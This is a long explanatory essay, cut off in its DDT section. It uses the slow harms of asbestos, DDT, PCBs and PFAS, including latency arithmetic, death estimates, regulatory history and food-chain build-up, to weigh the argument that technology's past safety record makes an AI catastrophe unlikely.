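# DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS: the slow harms of industrial chemistry and the argument that technology has a clean record

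## The clean-record argument and the four substances

The clean-record argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because past technologies have not. It starts from the fact that incomes and life expectancy have risen over the same two centuries in which people took up steam engines, electricity, aircraft and computers. Critics usually respond by citing ozone depletion, leaded fuel and climate change, harms that built up for decades while the products that caused them sold well.

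Asbestos, DDT, PCBs and PFAS are four more such cases. Asbestos is a fireproof mineral fibre, DDT is an insecticide, PCBs are oils used in electrical equipment, and PFAS are chemicals used to make carpets stain-proof and jackets water-repellent. Each came into wide use because it did its job very well, and each proved harmful after it had spread around the world. How much they weaken the clean-record argument depends on which version of the argument is meant and on how fairly the four represent technology in general.

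### Forecasting from past cases

Suppose a household wants to know whether its new dishwasher will break down within five years. It could study the pump and the wiring. It could also ask fifty neighbours who own dishwashers and, if ten had a breakdown within five years, start from a chance of one in five. The neighbours' fifty machines are a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate the risk of a new one. The one in five is the base rate, the share of the reference class in which the outcome occurred. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses. It runs the dishwasher, the lamps, the trams and the factory that made the dishwasher. Nobody can estimate its risks in the same way, because there is no similarly large group of comparable technologies.

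The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) defines a general purpose technology as one that is widely used, keeps improving, and makes innovation possible in the sectors that apply it. Its examples are steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet. Industrial chemistry therefore belongs in the same category as electricity, while DDT, one of its many thousands of products, is more like the dishwasher. Asbestos fits this description less well because it is mined, though it took an industry to turn it into pipes and brake linings.

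The case for starting from a base rate rests mostly on its track record. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's conclusion that forecasts based on comparable cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand. It also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's observation that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

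The difficulty is choosing the reference class. If the household surveys all kitchen appliances instead of dishwashers, the rate changes although the machine has not. With AI, this choice matters a great deal. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 forecasters and specialists argue for eight weeks about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the sceptical group's median estimate was 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Freitas-Groff calls this sort of exchange "reference-class tennis", but argues that it at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number.

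The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* groups AI with electricity and the internet for predicting how fast it will spread and how it will affect the economy. But *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, rejects the usual reference classes for extinction, arguing that none of them bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If that is right, the clean-record argument fails too, because the history of technology can neither raise nor lower the estimate of extinction risk.

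### Three versions of the claim

People who appeal to the clean record may mean any of the following:

- The survival version: no technology has destroyed the civilisation that invented it.
- The mass-death version: no technology has directly caused an event that killed a noticeable share of humanity.
- The false-alarm version: alarms about new technologies usually prove false, so the alarm about AI probably will too.

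The best-known image for the survival version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to pulling balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Most have been white, some grey, and none so far black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Evidence for this version has to be a tally of dangerous inventions and what happened to the civilisations that made them. That tally is short, and it is awkward as evidence because only survivors can make it.

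Freitas-Groff works out how much a short, spotless tally is worth. He counts past inventions that a reasonable person at the time might have feared would end humanity. None did. He then starts from a standard neutral assumption about the unknown risk, the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a disaster and half a safe outcome to the count. After *n* safe inventions the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

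0.5 / (*n* + 1), or equivalently 1 / (2*n* + 2).

Grouping the threatening inventions into ten broad categories gives an estimated risk of 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, for each category. Counting them singly, which gives roughly ninety, lowers the estimate to about 0.5 per cent each. The estimate therefore changes ninefold depending on how the inventions are counted. The upper end is even less certain. With ten categories, a true risk of 37 per cent each would still produce an unbroken run of safe outcomes one time in a hundred. Freitas-Groff thinks the central figures are probably too high, because they ignore everything else known about human survival. But they do show that an unbroken safe record is weak evidence when it covers only ten cases.

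None of the four substances came close to destroying a civilisation, so they cannot refute the survival version of the argument. But they bear on it indirectly. One of the imagined black balls in *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 20 degrees. In that scenario, a great many drivers and electricity users each add very slightly to the damage, without anyone intending harm. The four substances are real but much milder examples of that mechanism.

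The mass-death version of the argument needs death tolls, and Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, collected some in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He merged Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters and found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1 per cent of the people then alive. Seventeen of them killed at least 1 per cent in less than a decade. He also looked at technological disasters, whose death tolls were far smaller, and concluded that no technology had caused a catastrophe by his definition. This is the most careful support the clean-record argument has, but it depends on deaths being recorded as events with a date, a toll and a name. A list of famines and wars has no obvious place for people who die one at a time, in different hospitals, of something they breathed in at work decades earlier.

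Neither Bostrom nor Steinhardt concludes from the safety record of past technologies that future ones will be safe. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck. Steinhardt grants that the harmlessness of earlier technologies should lower one's starting estimate of the risk from AI, but he then raises the estimate because AI, like epidemics and armies, can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate. His base rate implies about a 5 per cent chance, over 25 years, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and he expects AI to add 10 percentage points.

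The false-alarm version has more wholehearted defenders. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay for his venture-capital firm a16z, wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He conceded that many new technologies had also led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that stories of groundless fear, such as the old alarm over coffee, are easy to collect, but so are stories of too little fear, such as those of tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. To use the pattern as evidence, one would have to show that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers, which the post describes as somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

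Testing the clean-record argument requires a sample of warnings that records how each turned out, and a sample of real dangers that records who warned of each and when. Death tolls are little help. Chemicals suit this test better than most technologies because regulators, courts and companies have left extensive records.

### Why four more cases

Ozone depletion, leaded fuel and climate change are a small sample, and they are not fully independent, because the American chemist Thomas Midgley developed both leaded petrol and the first of the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer. A defender of the clean record could fairly attribute two of the three to one man's bad luck, and could add that the leaded petrol episode ended well. Scientific American's *We Can Live without Fossil Fuels* recounts that the United States began phasing it out in 1973, that Algeria became the last country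 to ban it in 2021, and that, according to one study, average American blood lead fell by 90 percent between 1976 and 1995.

If a building material, an insecticide, an electrical fluid and a fabric coating, introduced in different decades for different purposes, all caused similar trouble, then Midgley does not explain the pattern. But these four substances are well known because they did harm. They can show how such harm comes about and why it goes unnoticed, but not how common it is, because that would also require counting the chemicals that caused no trouble.

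| Substance | What it is | Large-scale use began | What it was good for | Main harm | First wide restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Six naturally occurring fibrous minerals | Late 1800s | Fireproofing, insulation, cement sheets and pipes, brakes | Lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen) and scarring of the lungs | 1970s and 1980s; first national ban on all uses in 1983 |
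| DDT | A synthetic chlorine-based insecticide | 1940s | Killing malaria mosquitoes, typhus lice and crop pests | Build-up in food chains; thin eggshells and failed breeding in birds of prey | Around 1970; United States in 1972 |
| PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) | A family of 209 synthetic chlorine-based compounds, mostly oily liquids | About 1930 | Insulating fluid for transformers and capacitors that does not easily burn | Contamination of wildlife and people worldwide; cancer and harm to development | 1970s |
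| PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) | Thousands of synthetic compounds with very strong carbon–fluorine bonds | About 1950 | Non-stick, stain-proof and water-repellent coatings; firefighting foam | Contaminated drinking water and blood; links to kidney cancer, high cholesterol and weaker vaccine response | 2000s, and then only for single members of the family such as PFOS |

The starting date for asbestos is a matter of judgement. People in Finland were strengthening clay pots with it about 4,500 years ago, according to Virta's *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (2006). It became available in industrial quantities only after miners opened large deposits in Canada, Russia and South Africa in the late 1800s. World output then more than tripled between 1900 and 1910. The 1983 date refers to Iceland and comes from IISD's *Asbestos*, a guest article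 by the Mesothelioma Cancer Alliance, an advocacy group.

In the table, the interval between first large-scale use and first wide restriction is under thirty years for DDT, a little over forty for PCBs, more than fifty for PFAS and most of a century for asbestos. These intervals do not measure negligence, because they combine the time it took for the harm to appear, for scientists to notice it and for governments to act. The last column also does not mark the end of use. Virta estimates that the world produced about 181 million tonnes of asbestos from 1900 through 2003, roughly half of it after 1976, when the health concerns were already public.

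### What makes a harm slow

Slow harm is damage that appears long after exposure, is spread over many people or places, and is hard to trace to its cause. Persistence also helps to identify it.

Delay, which doctors call latency, is the time between exposure and the appearance of harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports that asbestos diseases are still increasing even in countries that banned the material more than twenty years ago, because the people now falling ill breathed the fibres before the ban. Persistence is resistance to breakdown in the environment or the body. Scientists usually measure it as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a given amount to disappear. A persistent substance continues to reach people after production stops. Asbestos, for instance, stays in walls and ceilings, and the WHO also warns that maintenance and demolition workers will need protection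 from it for many years.

How widely a harm is spread matters politically as much as medically. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* calls delayed side effects of this kind "bite-back". It points out that when the harm is spread thinly over a large population, whoever caused it has no incentive to pay for a remedy until regulators or courts require one.

Harm is hard to trace to a substance when the same disease often has other causes. WHO cites an estimate that asbestos accounts for about half of all work-related lung cancers, yet a doctor generally cannot tell whether asbestos, cigarettes or both caused a particular tumour. Mesothelioma is much easier to trace, since 85 to 90 per cent of cases in men come from asbestos exposure at work. How easily harm can be traced therefore depends on the disease as well as the substance.

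A chemical explosion has none of the four features of a slow harm. In August 2020 about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate blew up in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. The deaths and injuries began within seconds, the destruction centred on one city, the explosive was gone afterwards, and the cause was widely known within hours. The danger had existed for years, because officials had left the cargo in a warehouse, but the harm began only with the explosion. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the harm either. An explosion can kill more people than a slow harm does and still appear at once in any list of disasters.

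Tobacco is a harder test. Its harm is delayed, since lung cancer typically follows decades of smoking, and widespread, with over a billion smokers. Tracing the harm was difficult but manageable. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States compared lung-cancer patients with other patients by asking how much they smoked, which people knew. People would have needed a blood test to answer the same question about PFAS. Tobacco mostly lacks persistence, because the smoke clears and a smoker's risk of lung cancer falls after quitting. It therefore counts as a slow harm, but a more reversible one. If a country gave up cigarettes, its former smokers would go on dying from them for decades, but children born afterwards would escape the harm, whereas PFAS would remain in drinking water long enough to expose children born after a country stopped making them.

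## Asbestos and disease that appears decades after exposure

The delay between exposure and disease is clearer for asbestos than for DDT, PCBs or PFAS, because mesothelioma rarely has any other cause and researchers have tracked large groups of asbestos workers for decades.

The six asbestos minerals were useful because their fibres are strong and flexible, withstand heat and chemicals, and conduct electricity poorly, according to the US Geological Survey's page *Asbestos Statistics and Information*. Textile mills spun asbestos into fireproof cloth, shipyards packed it around steam pipes, and builders used it to keep thin cement sheets from cracking. Nearly all of the world's output is chrysotile, or white asbestos, which has soft, curly fibres. Amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue) have straight, stiff fibres and belong to the amphibole family of minerals.

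### How the fibres cause disease

Sawing an asbestos board or stripping an old pipe fills the air with fibres far too thin to see. Gilham, Rake and colleagues (2015), in *Pleural mesothelioma and lung cancer risks in relation to occupational history*, measured fibres in lung tissue from British patients and found a median width of 0.3 micrometres for amosite and 0.09 for chrysotile. A human hair is a few hundred times wider. Fibres this thin reach the air sacs deep in the lung, where white blood cells called macrophages normally swallow and remove dust. A long fibre does not fit inside a macrophage, so the cell leaks irritating chemicals or dies. More cells arrive, and the inflammation continues for as long as the fibre stays, which can be decades for amphibole fibres such as amosite.

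In asbestosis, which generally requires heavy exposure, scar tissue may eventually replace so much of the lung that the person struggles to breathe. Long irritation from the fibres can also cause lung cancer, as can the direct damage they do to the chromosomes of dividing cells. Some fibres reach the thin lining around the lungs or the abdomen, where they can cause mesothelioma. This cancer is almost always fatal, often within a year of the first symptoms, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

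Smoking makes asbestos-related lung cancer much more common but does not affect the risk of mesothelioma. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, found that North American insulation workers had roughly five times the expected rate of lung cancer whether or not they smoked. Because smokers start from a far higher rate, the same fivefold increase causes many more deaths among them.

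### The studies that settled the matter

Factory inspectors had described asbestosis long before 1955, and German researchers had reported lung cancer in asbestosis patients in 1938. But no one had yet compared asbestos workers' deaths with the number that would have occurred anyway. The British epidemiologist Richard Doll did this in 1955, using the staff of an English asbestos textile factory. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes his study of 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of the works. Doll calculated from national death rates that 15.4 of them would be expected to have died, but 39 had. Lung cancer had killed 11 men, compared with an expected 0.8.

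Eleven deaths is a small number, but the chance of seeing at least that many would be about one in a billion if the true average were 0.8. Smoking cannot explain the excess either. Most British men smoked at the time, so the national rate Doll used for comparison already included the effect of tobacco.

Evidence on mesothelioma came next, in 1960, when the pathologist Christopher Wagner and two colleagues in South Africa, Sleggs and Marchand, described 33 patients with mesothelioma of the lung lining, 22 men and 11 women. All but one had probably been near crocidolite asbestos, most of them in the hills of the north-western Cape where companies mined it. Wagner had no comparison group, normally a serious weakness, but the tumour was so rare elsewhere in South Africa that a cluster of 33 was strong evidence without one. Many of the patients had never worked in a mine and had only lived near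 one, some as children. *The Association between the Histological Subtypes of Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* credits Wagner with establishing the link and puts the usual delay between exposure and disease at about 20 to 40 years.

In 1964, Irving Selikoff, a physician in New York, worked with Jacob Churg and Cuyler Hammond to test whether the harm from asbestos was limited to unusually dusty workplaces such as mines and textile mills. They studied men who installed finished insulation on building sites, where exposure was lighter and intermittent. Using union records, they identified 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943 and traced them through 1962. Cancer of the lung or its lining had killed 45 of them, compared with 6.6 expected from national rates. Of the 255 deaths from all causes, four were from mesothelioma and twelve from asbestosis.

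Doll and Selikoff deliberately picked men whose exposure had begun about twenty years earlier or more. Including more recent recruits would have diluted the excess disease, and a study of recent recruits alone would probably have found none. The industry kept growing after these findings, and world asbestos output rose from an estimated 3.3 million tonnes in 1968 to 4.6 million in 1973, according to *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986*.

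### The arithmetic of delay

Selikoff went on to follow 17,800 members of the insulation workers' union in the United States and Canada from 1967 to 1979. With 236 mesothelioma deaths to work from, Peto and colleagues could ask how the risk grew with time. They fitted a simple formula to the men who had started work between 1922 and 1946:

yearly death rate = *b* × *t*^*k*

Here *t* is the number of years since a man first breathed asbestos. The exponent *k* sets how steeply the risk climbs, and *b* sets its overall level, which depends on the type of fibre, the amount of dust and the length of exposure. The best fit had *k* = 3.2, with a standard error of 0.36, and *b* = 4.37 × 10⁻⁸. The researchers preferred to say that *k* lies between 3 and 4.

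Doubling the time since first exposure multiplies the yearly rate by 2^3.2, or about 9.2. A man's yearly risk 40 years after he started the job is therefore about nine times what it was at 20 years.

The total number of deaths grows faster still. Adding up the yearly rates from the start to year *T* gives

*b* × *T*^(*k*+1) / (*k*+1)

so the share of the 40-year toll that has appeared by year 20 is (20/40)^4.2, or about 5 per cent. The level *b* cancels out. Less dust means fewer deaths, but the deaths that do occur are spread over the years in the same way. The table applies the fitted numbers to 1,000 insulation workers and ignores deaths from other causes.

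| Years since first exposure | Mesothelioma deaths per 1,000 men in that year | Share of the 40-year toll reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.3 per cent |
| 20 | 0.6 | 5 per cent |
| 30 | 2.3 | 30 per cent |
| 40 | 5.8 | 100 per cent |

The estimate that 5 per cent of the toll is reached by year 20 depends on the exponent. An exponent of 2.5, the lowest the researchers thought would fit, raises it to 9 per cent, and an exponent of 4 lowers it to 3 per cent. They also tried a formula in which the rate is zero for ten years and then rises with the square of the time after that. It fitted the early years better and the later years equally well. It also gives a ninefold rise in the rate between years 20 and 40, with about 4 per cent of the toll reached by year 20.

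A man's age when he started work did not affect this timetable, but men who started young were much more likely to live long enough to fall ill. Peto and colleagues calculated that about 15 per cent of insulation workers who started at 20 would die of mesothelioma before they reached 80, compared with 7 per cent of those who started at 30 and 3 per cent of those who started at 40.

### Reading a clean record too early

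Suppose a doctor follows 1,000 new insulation workers for ten years and sees no cases of mesothelioma. The formula predicts only 0.16 deaths among them by then, so the chance of seeing none is about 85 per cent even though the dust is deadly. If the dust were harmless, the chance would be close to 100 per cent. A doctor who began by thinking the dust equally likely to be deadly or harmless should therefore now think it only about 54 per cent likely to be harmless.

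After twenty years, the formula predicts about three deaths. The chance of seeing none falls to 5 per cent, and a record with no deaths would justify about 95 per cent confidence that the dust was safe. Twenty years is therefore long enough to detect the danger, provided that someone has kept a list of the 1,000 men and checks what each one died of. Without such a list, three deaths in two decades would look like bad luck. Anyone who did notice them would still badly underestimate the problem, because about 95 per cent of the deaths expected over 40 years would still be to come.

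Having more users does not necessarily make up for a shorter period of use. If the formula with the ten-year lag is right, no cases of the disease would appear in the first decade, whether a thousand workers were exposed or a million.

Investigators made a mistake similar to the doctor's in American shipyards during the Second World War. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes a medical survey of four naval yards that found three cases of asbestosis among the men who covered pipes. All three had worked in air above the recommended dust limit, and the investigators concluded that pipe covering was safe below it. But the great majority of the workers had less than five years of exposure. The survey could detect disease that developed quickly in very dusty air, but it provided almost no evidence about disease that developed more slowly or at lower dust levels.

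Some asbestos diseases appear sooner. Peto and colleagues note that the excess of lung cancer rises sharply within about ten years of intense exposure in middle age. This excess could have been an earlier warning, but the far larger number of lung cancers caused by tobacco hid it.

Because disease can appear decades after exposure, a technology's age can matter more than its number of users in judging whether a clean record shows it is safe. A lack of recorded harm does not mean that a new material is probably dangerous, since harmless materials and slow-acting harmful ones look nearly the same for the first ten years.

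### British asbestos and British deaths

Britain has the world's highest mesothelioma rate and some of the best records. Kazan-Allen reports in *Asbestos Profile* that raw asbestos imports rose from 24,000 tonnes in 1930 to 174,000 tonnes in 1975. Exposure to the most dangerous types peaked somewhat earlier. Gilham and colleagues found that crocidolite had gone out of use by 1970 and amosite by 1980. Chrysotile imports ended only around 2000.

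Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, worked backwards from death certificates to estimate when asbestos exposure had been greatest. They used a more elaborate version of the power formula, in which each year's exposure adds a risk that grows slowly. The model fitted best with exposure peaking in 1967, or in 1962 if it assumed that the lungs gradually clear the fibres. Mesothelioma killed 153 people in Britain in 1968, so an official who looked at the death toll around the time of peak exposure would have seen a rare disease.

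Deaths then rose for more than forty years while exposure fell. Gardner, Acheson and Winter (1982), in *Mortality from mesothelioma of the pleura during 1968-78 in England and Wales*, found that yearly deaths from mesothelioma of the lung lining rose by about 75 per cent over those eleven years, although imports of amphibole asbestos had been falling quickly since the mid-1960s. The British total had reached 1,848 a year by 2001. HSE puts the average for 2011 to 2020 at 2,508 a year and the figure for 2024 at 2,146. Deaths therefore levelled off nearly half a century after exposure peaked and have only recently begun to fall.

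The 2005 forecast by Hodgson and colleagues is a fair test of the formula. They expected deaths to peak between 2011 and 2015 at about 2,130 a year, with a range of 1,950 to 2,450. The timing was roughly right, but deaths levelled off above the top of that range and stayed there through the decade. Earlier forecasts had been too high, with a peak of 2,700 to 3,300 deaths a year among men alone. The 2005 forecast also put the total from 1968 to 2050 at about 90,000 deaths, 65,000 of them after 2001. On those figures, more than 70 per cent of the deaths come after Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999.

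Mesothelioma is rare among younger people, which suggests that the restrictions worked. Only three of the 2,542 people in Britain who died of it in 2015 were born after 1975, according to *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain*. This evidence needs some caution, because people born after 1975 were at most about 40 that year, and by the same formula few of them would yet have fallen ill from exposure at work.

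### Estimating deaths worldwide

The WHO estimates that asbestos exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. Researchers can count mesotheliomas where hospitals diagnose them reliably, but they have to infer how many lung cancers asbestos caused.

The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of such worldwide figures, uses a country's mesothelioma death rate to estimate what share of its lung cancers asbestos caused. Its researchers subtract the rate they would expect without asbestos and divide the remainder by the excess found among heavily exposed workers. The result indicates how much asbestos the population has breathed. They then combine it with the increase in lung cancer seen in studies of workers to calculate the share. *Estimating the asbestos-related lung cancer burden from mesothelioma mortality* (McCormack, Peto and colleagues, 2012) also estimated lung cancers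 from mesothelioma deaths.

Britain's count of asbestos deaths depends on an uncertain estimate of deaths from asbestos-related lung cancer. HSE's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* puts the total at around 5,000 a year: 2,146 from mesothelioma, about the same number from lung cancer, and 503 in which the death certificate mentions asbestosis. The lung-cancer figure assumes one such death for every mesothelioma death. Gilham and colleagues compared the amount of asbestos in the lungs of 133 mesothelioma patients and 262 lung-cancer patients, and estimated a ratio of 0.55 for men born in the 1940s. Applying that ratio to the British figures would lower the total to about 3,800.

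The worldwide figure rests on even weaker data. Many countries have few doctors who can recognise mesothelioma, and missed cases also lower the estimate of lung cancers. The WHO's figure excludes exposure in homes and neighbourhoods. The data are good enough to show that asbestos kills a very large number of people every year, but a difference of several tens of thousands between two published estimates means little.

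### The case for "controlled use" of chrysotile

Chrysotile producers and governments that support them accept that crocidolite and amosite were disasters. They argue that chrysotile is different enough to use safely if factories control the dust and bind the fibres in cement.

Much of the biological evidence supports the claim that chrysotile is less dangerous than other types of asbestos. Gilham and colleagues report that half of the chrysotile in a lung disappears within a few months. Chrysotile made up 89 per cent of the asbestos that Britain imported in the second half of the twentieth century, but about 2 per cent of the fibres they found in patients' lungs. *Occupational, domestic and environmental mesothelioma risks in the British population* puts the mesothelioma risk from amosite at roughly a hundred times that from chrysotile. Hodgson and colleagues found that the mixture of imports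 that best matched the exposure pattern behind British deaths gave no weight to chrysotile.

These findings are about mesothelioma, but most of the deaths linked to chrysotile are from lung cancer. In the studies of chrysotile workers that HSE summarises, there were more than 500 excess deaths from lung cancer and 55 from mesothelioma. For crocidolite, there were 160 from lung cancer and 341 from mesothelioma. The groups differed in size and dust exposure, so the totals can't be used to rank the two fibres by danger. But a comparison based on mesothelioma alone leaves out about nine-tenths of the cancer deaths from chrysotile. The differences between fibre types are also much smaller for lung cancer than for mesothelioma.

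A fibre can do damage before it dissolves, so fast clearance does not prove safety either. Peto and colleagues counted seven mesotheliomas in a textile factory that used mainly chrysotile, and thought it might be "dangerously optimistic" to blame them on the occasional use of crocidolite. Later measurements of fibres in lungs have made that explanation more plausible than it was in 1982. Researchers still dispute how much mesothelioma pure chrysotile causes, but it clearly causes much less than the amphiboles do.

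The other half of the defence, that use is "controlled", is harder to support. A factory owner can install fans and wet the dust, but has no say over a carpenter who cuts the finished sheet with a power saw or a crew that demolishes the building fifty years later. British carpenters cut amosite board this way through the 1970s and into the 1980s. HSE cites an estimate that building work accounts for about 46 per cent of mesotheliomas among British men born in the 1940s, and carpentry alone for 17 per cent. Those deaths came mostly from amosite, so they do not measure the danger of chrysotile, but they do show that control can fail after the material leaves the factory. A country that relies on controlled use today will have to wait thirty years or more to find out whether its controls were good enough.

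### Where asbestos is still in use

World asbestos consumption was about 930,000 tonnes in 2025, down from roughly 2 million in 2000, according to the USGS commodity summary of February 2026. The summary lists four producing countries: Russia with 310,000 tonnes, China and Kazakhstan with 250,000 each, and Brazil with 150,000. Most demand comes from Asia, for roofing sheets, cement pipes and other building materials.

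The decline may be smaller than it looks. In *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, Kazan-Allen (2026) noticed that Russia's output had averaged about 715,000 tonnes a year over the previous five years. An unnamed source told her that the low Russian figures were "a bit of a mirage" and that newer data showed normal production. The correction is more credible because Kazan-Allen campaigns for a worldwide ban and would have welcomed a collapse in Russian mining. If Russia produced its usual amount, the world total for 2025 would be closer to 1.4 million tonnes.

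Brazil has continued to produce asbestos despite a legal ban. Its Supreme Federal Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. In 2024 the state of Goiás, home of the country's only producer, passed a law that gave the mine five more years. That period begins only when the company and the state agree on a closure plan, which they had not done as of September 2025.

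### The American bans of 1989 and 2024

The United States used 803,000 tonnes of asbestos in 1973, its highest annual total on record. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

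The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the agency had not properly considered anything milder than a ban. It also faulted the EPA for neglecting the possible dangers of substitutes and for calculating costs and benefits only to the year 2000, a short horizon for diseases that take decades to appear. The court did not find asbestos harmless. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016.

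By then lawsuits and substitutes had ended most American use without a ban. The EPA's second rule, issued in March 2024, covers the few continuing uses of chrysotile, chiefly gaskets, vehicle brakes and the diaphragms that some chlorine plants use to separate chemicals. Most of those plants must stop using asbestos by 2029 and the rest by 2036. The United States used only about 50 tonnes of raw fibre in 2025. The EPA began reconsidering the rule that year but stopped in July.

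Chemical industry associations challenged the rule as too strict, while a steelworkers' union and a coalition of health groups and firefighters challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first ban, dismissed all the challenges. The judges held that none of the challengers had standing, the legal right to bring a case, which requires proof of an actual or imminent injury. Engelhardt (2026), writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, did not decide whether the ban was lawful, but noted that another panel of the court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits.

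*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's account of the ruling, describes how the firefighters cited government data showing that they have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, and lost because the judges dismissed their claim of increased risk as conjecture. This rule is hard to satisfy for a disease with a long latency, because people exposed to asbestos can show only a raised risk until they fall ill decades later, when it is too late to prevent the disease. The ban remains in force, but it applies only to continuing uses and leaves in place the asbestos already in American buildings.

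## DDT and build-up through the food chain

DDT did its best-documented damage to birds that nobody had sprayed. The birds took it in from their prey, which had taken it in from their own food, and the concentration rose at each step in the food chain. Ecologists call this rise biomagnification.

### Why DDT seemed safe

DDT kills insects by disrupting their nerves. A nerve cell fires when sodium rushes in through channels in its surface, and it resets when the channels close. DDT holds the channels open, so the nerve keeps firing until the insect goes into spasms and dies. A mosquito can absorb a fatal dose through its feet by resting on a sprayed wall, but human skin lets very little of the dry powder through.

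In 1939 the Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered that DDT kills insects. Typhus, which is spread by body lice, broke out in Naples in the winter of 1943–44, and Allied health teams blew louse powder, much of it DDT, under the clothes of more than a million people. The epidemic soon ended, and the powder did the people no obvious harm. In the 1950s Wayland Hayes of the US Public Health Service fed prison volunteers up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day for as long as 18 months and saw no signs of poisoning. These were sensible checks on whether DDT quickly poisons the person who receives it, but they could not have revealed harm to an animal several steps up a food chain, or a disease that takes decades to appear.

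DDT barely dissolves in water but dissolves well in fat. The kidneys remove substances that dissolve in water, so much of a dose of DDT stays in body fat. It also breaks down slowly in soil. After Arizona halted its use on farms in 1969, the half-life of the residues was about 7 years in irrigated soil and 2.5 years in unirrigated soil. Animals convert much of the DDT they absorb into a related compound, DDE, which is nearly harmless to insects but lasts even longer in the body.

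### How the concentration rises

Suppose a bird eats a share *f* of its own weight each day and absorbs a share *a* of the DDT in that food, and the DDT in its body has a half-life of *h* days. Its DDT level climbs until it loses as much each day as it takes in. At that point

concentration in the bird / concentration in its prey = 1.44 × *a* × *f* × *h*

where 1.44 (one divided by the natural logarithm of 2) converts a half-life into an average length of stay. Take a bird that eats a fifth of its weight a day and absorbs 90 per cent of the DDT. With a half-life of 100 days, the bird ends up with about 26 times the concentration in its prey. With a half-life of one day, it ends up with about a quarter of that concentration. The break-even point is about four days. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, but they show why a chemical that the body clears quickly does not biomagnify,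 however much of it an animal eats. The ratios also multiply along the chain, so three steps of five each give a 125-fold rise.

The best-known measurements come from a salt marsh on the south shore of Long Island, New York. Woodwell, Wurster and Isaacson (1967), in *DDT Residues in an East Coast Estuary*, found an average of 15 kilograms of DDT residues per hectare in the marsh soil and measured residues in the animals living around it. The table shows residues along one path up the food chain, in parts per million (milligrams per kilogram of animal).

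| Organism | Main food | DDT residues (ppm) | Multiple of plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | – | 0.04 | 1 |
| Silverside, a small fish | Plankton | 0.23 | 6 |
| Needlefish | Small fish | 2.07 | 52 |
| Cormorant | Fish | 26.4 | 660 |
| Ring-billed gull | Fish and scraps | 75 | about 1,900 |

Textbooks usually add the water at the bottom of the chain, at an estimated 0.00005 ppm. Plankton absorb DDT directly from the water, so the 800-fold jump from water to plankton is not biomagnification. Fish also absorb some through their gills, so their levels reflect both water and food. Birds have no gills, so the increase from fish to birds is the clearest evidence that DDT builds up through food. Woodwell and colleagues found 10 to 100 times as much DDT in birds as in fish, and noted that the highest levels were close to those in animals dying of DDT poisoning.

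The gull measurement is the least reliable in the table, since gulls roam widely and this one may have picked up some of its DDT elsewhere. One heavily sprayed marsh is also weak evidence about the wider world. But in *DDT Residues in Pacific Sea Birds*, published the same year, Risebrough, Menzel and colleagues (1967) reported that open-ocean birds could also carry high concentrations, which runoff from local spraying would not easily explain.

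### The evidence from eggshells

By the mid-1960s peregrine falcons had stopped breeding in the eastern United States, and in Britain they had fallen to less than half their pre-war numbers. Disease, shooting, egg collecting or a shortage of prey could have caused such declines, so the case against DDT depended on a more specific symptom, the thinning of the birds' eggshells.

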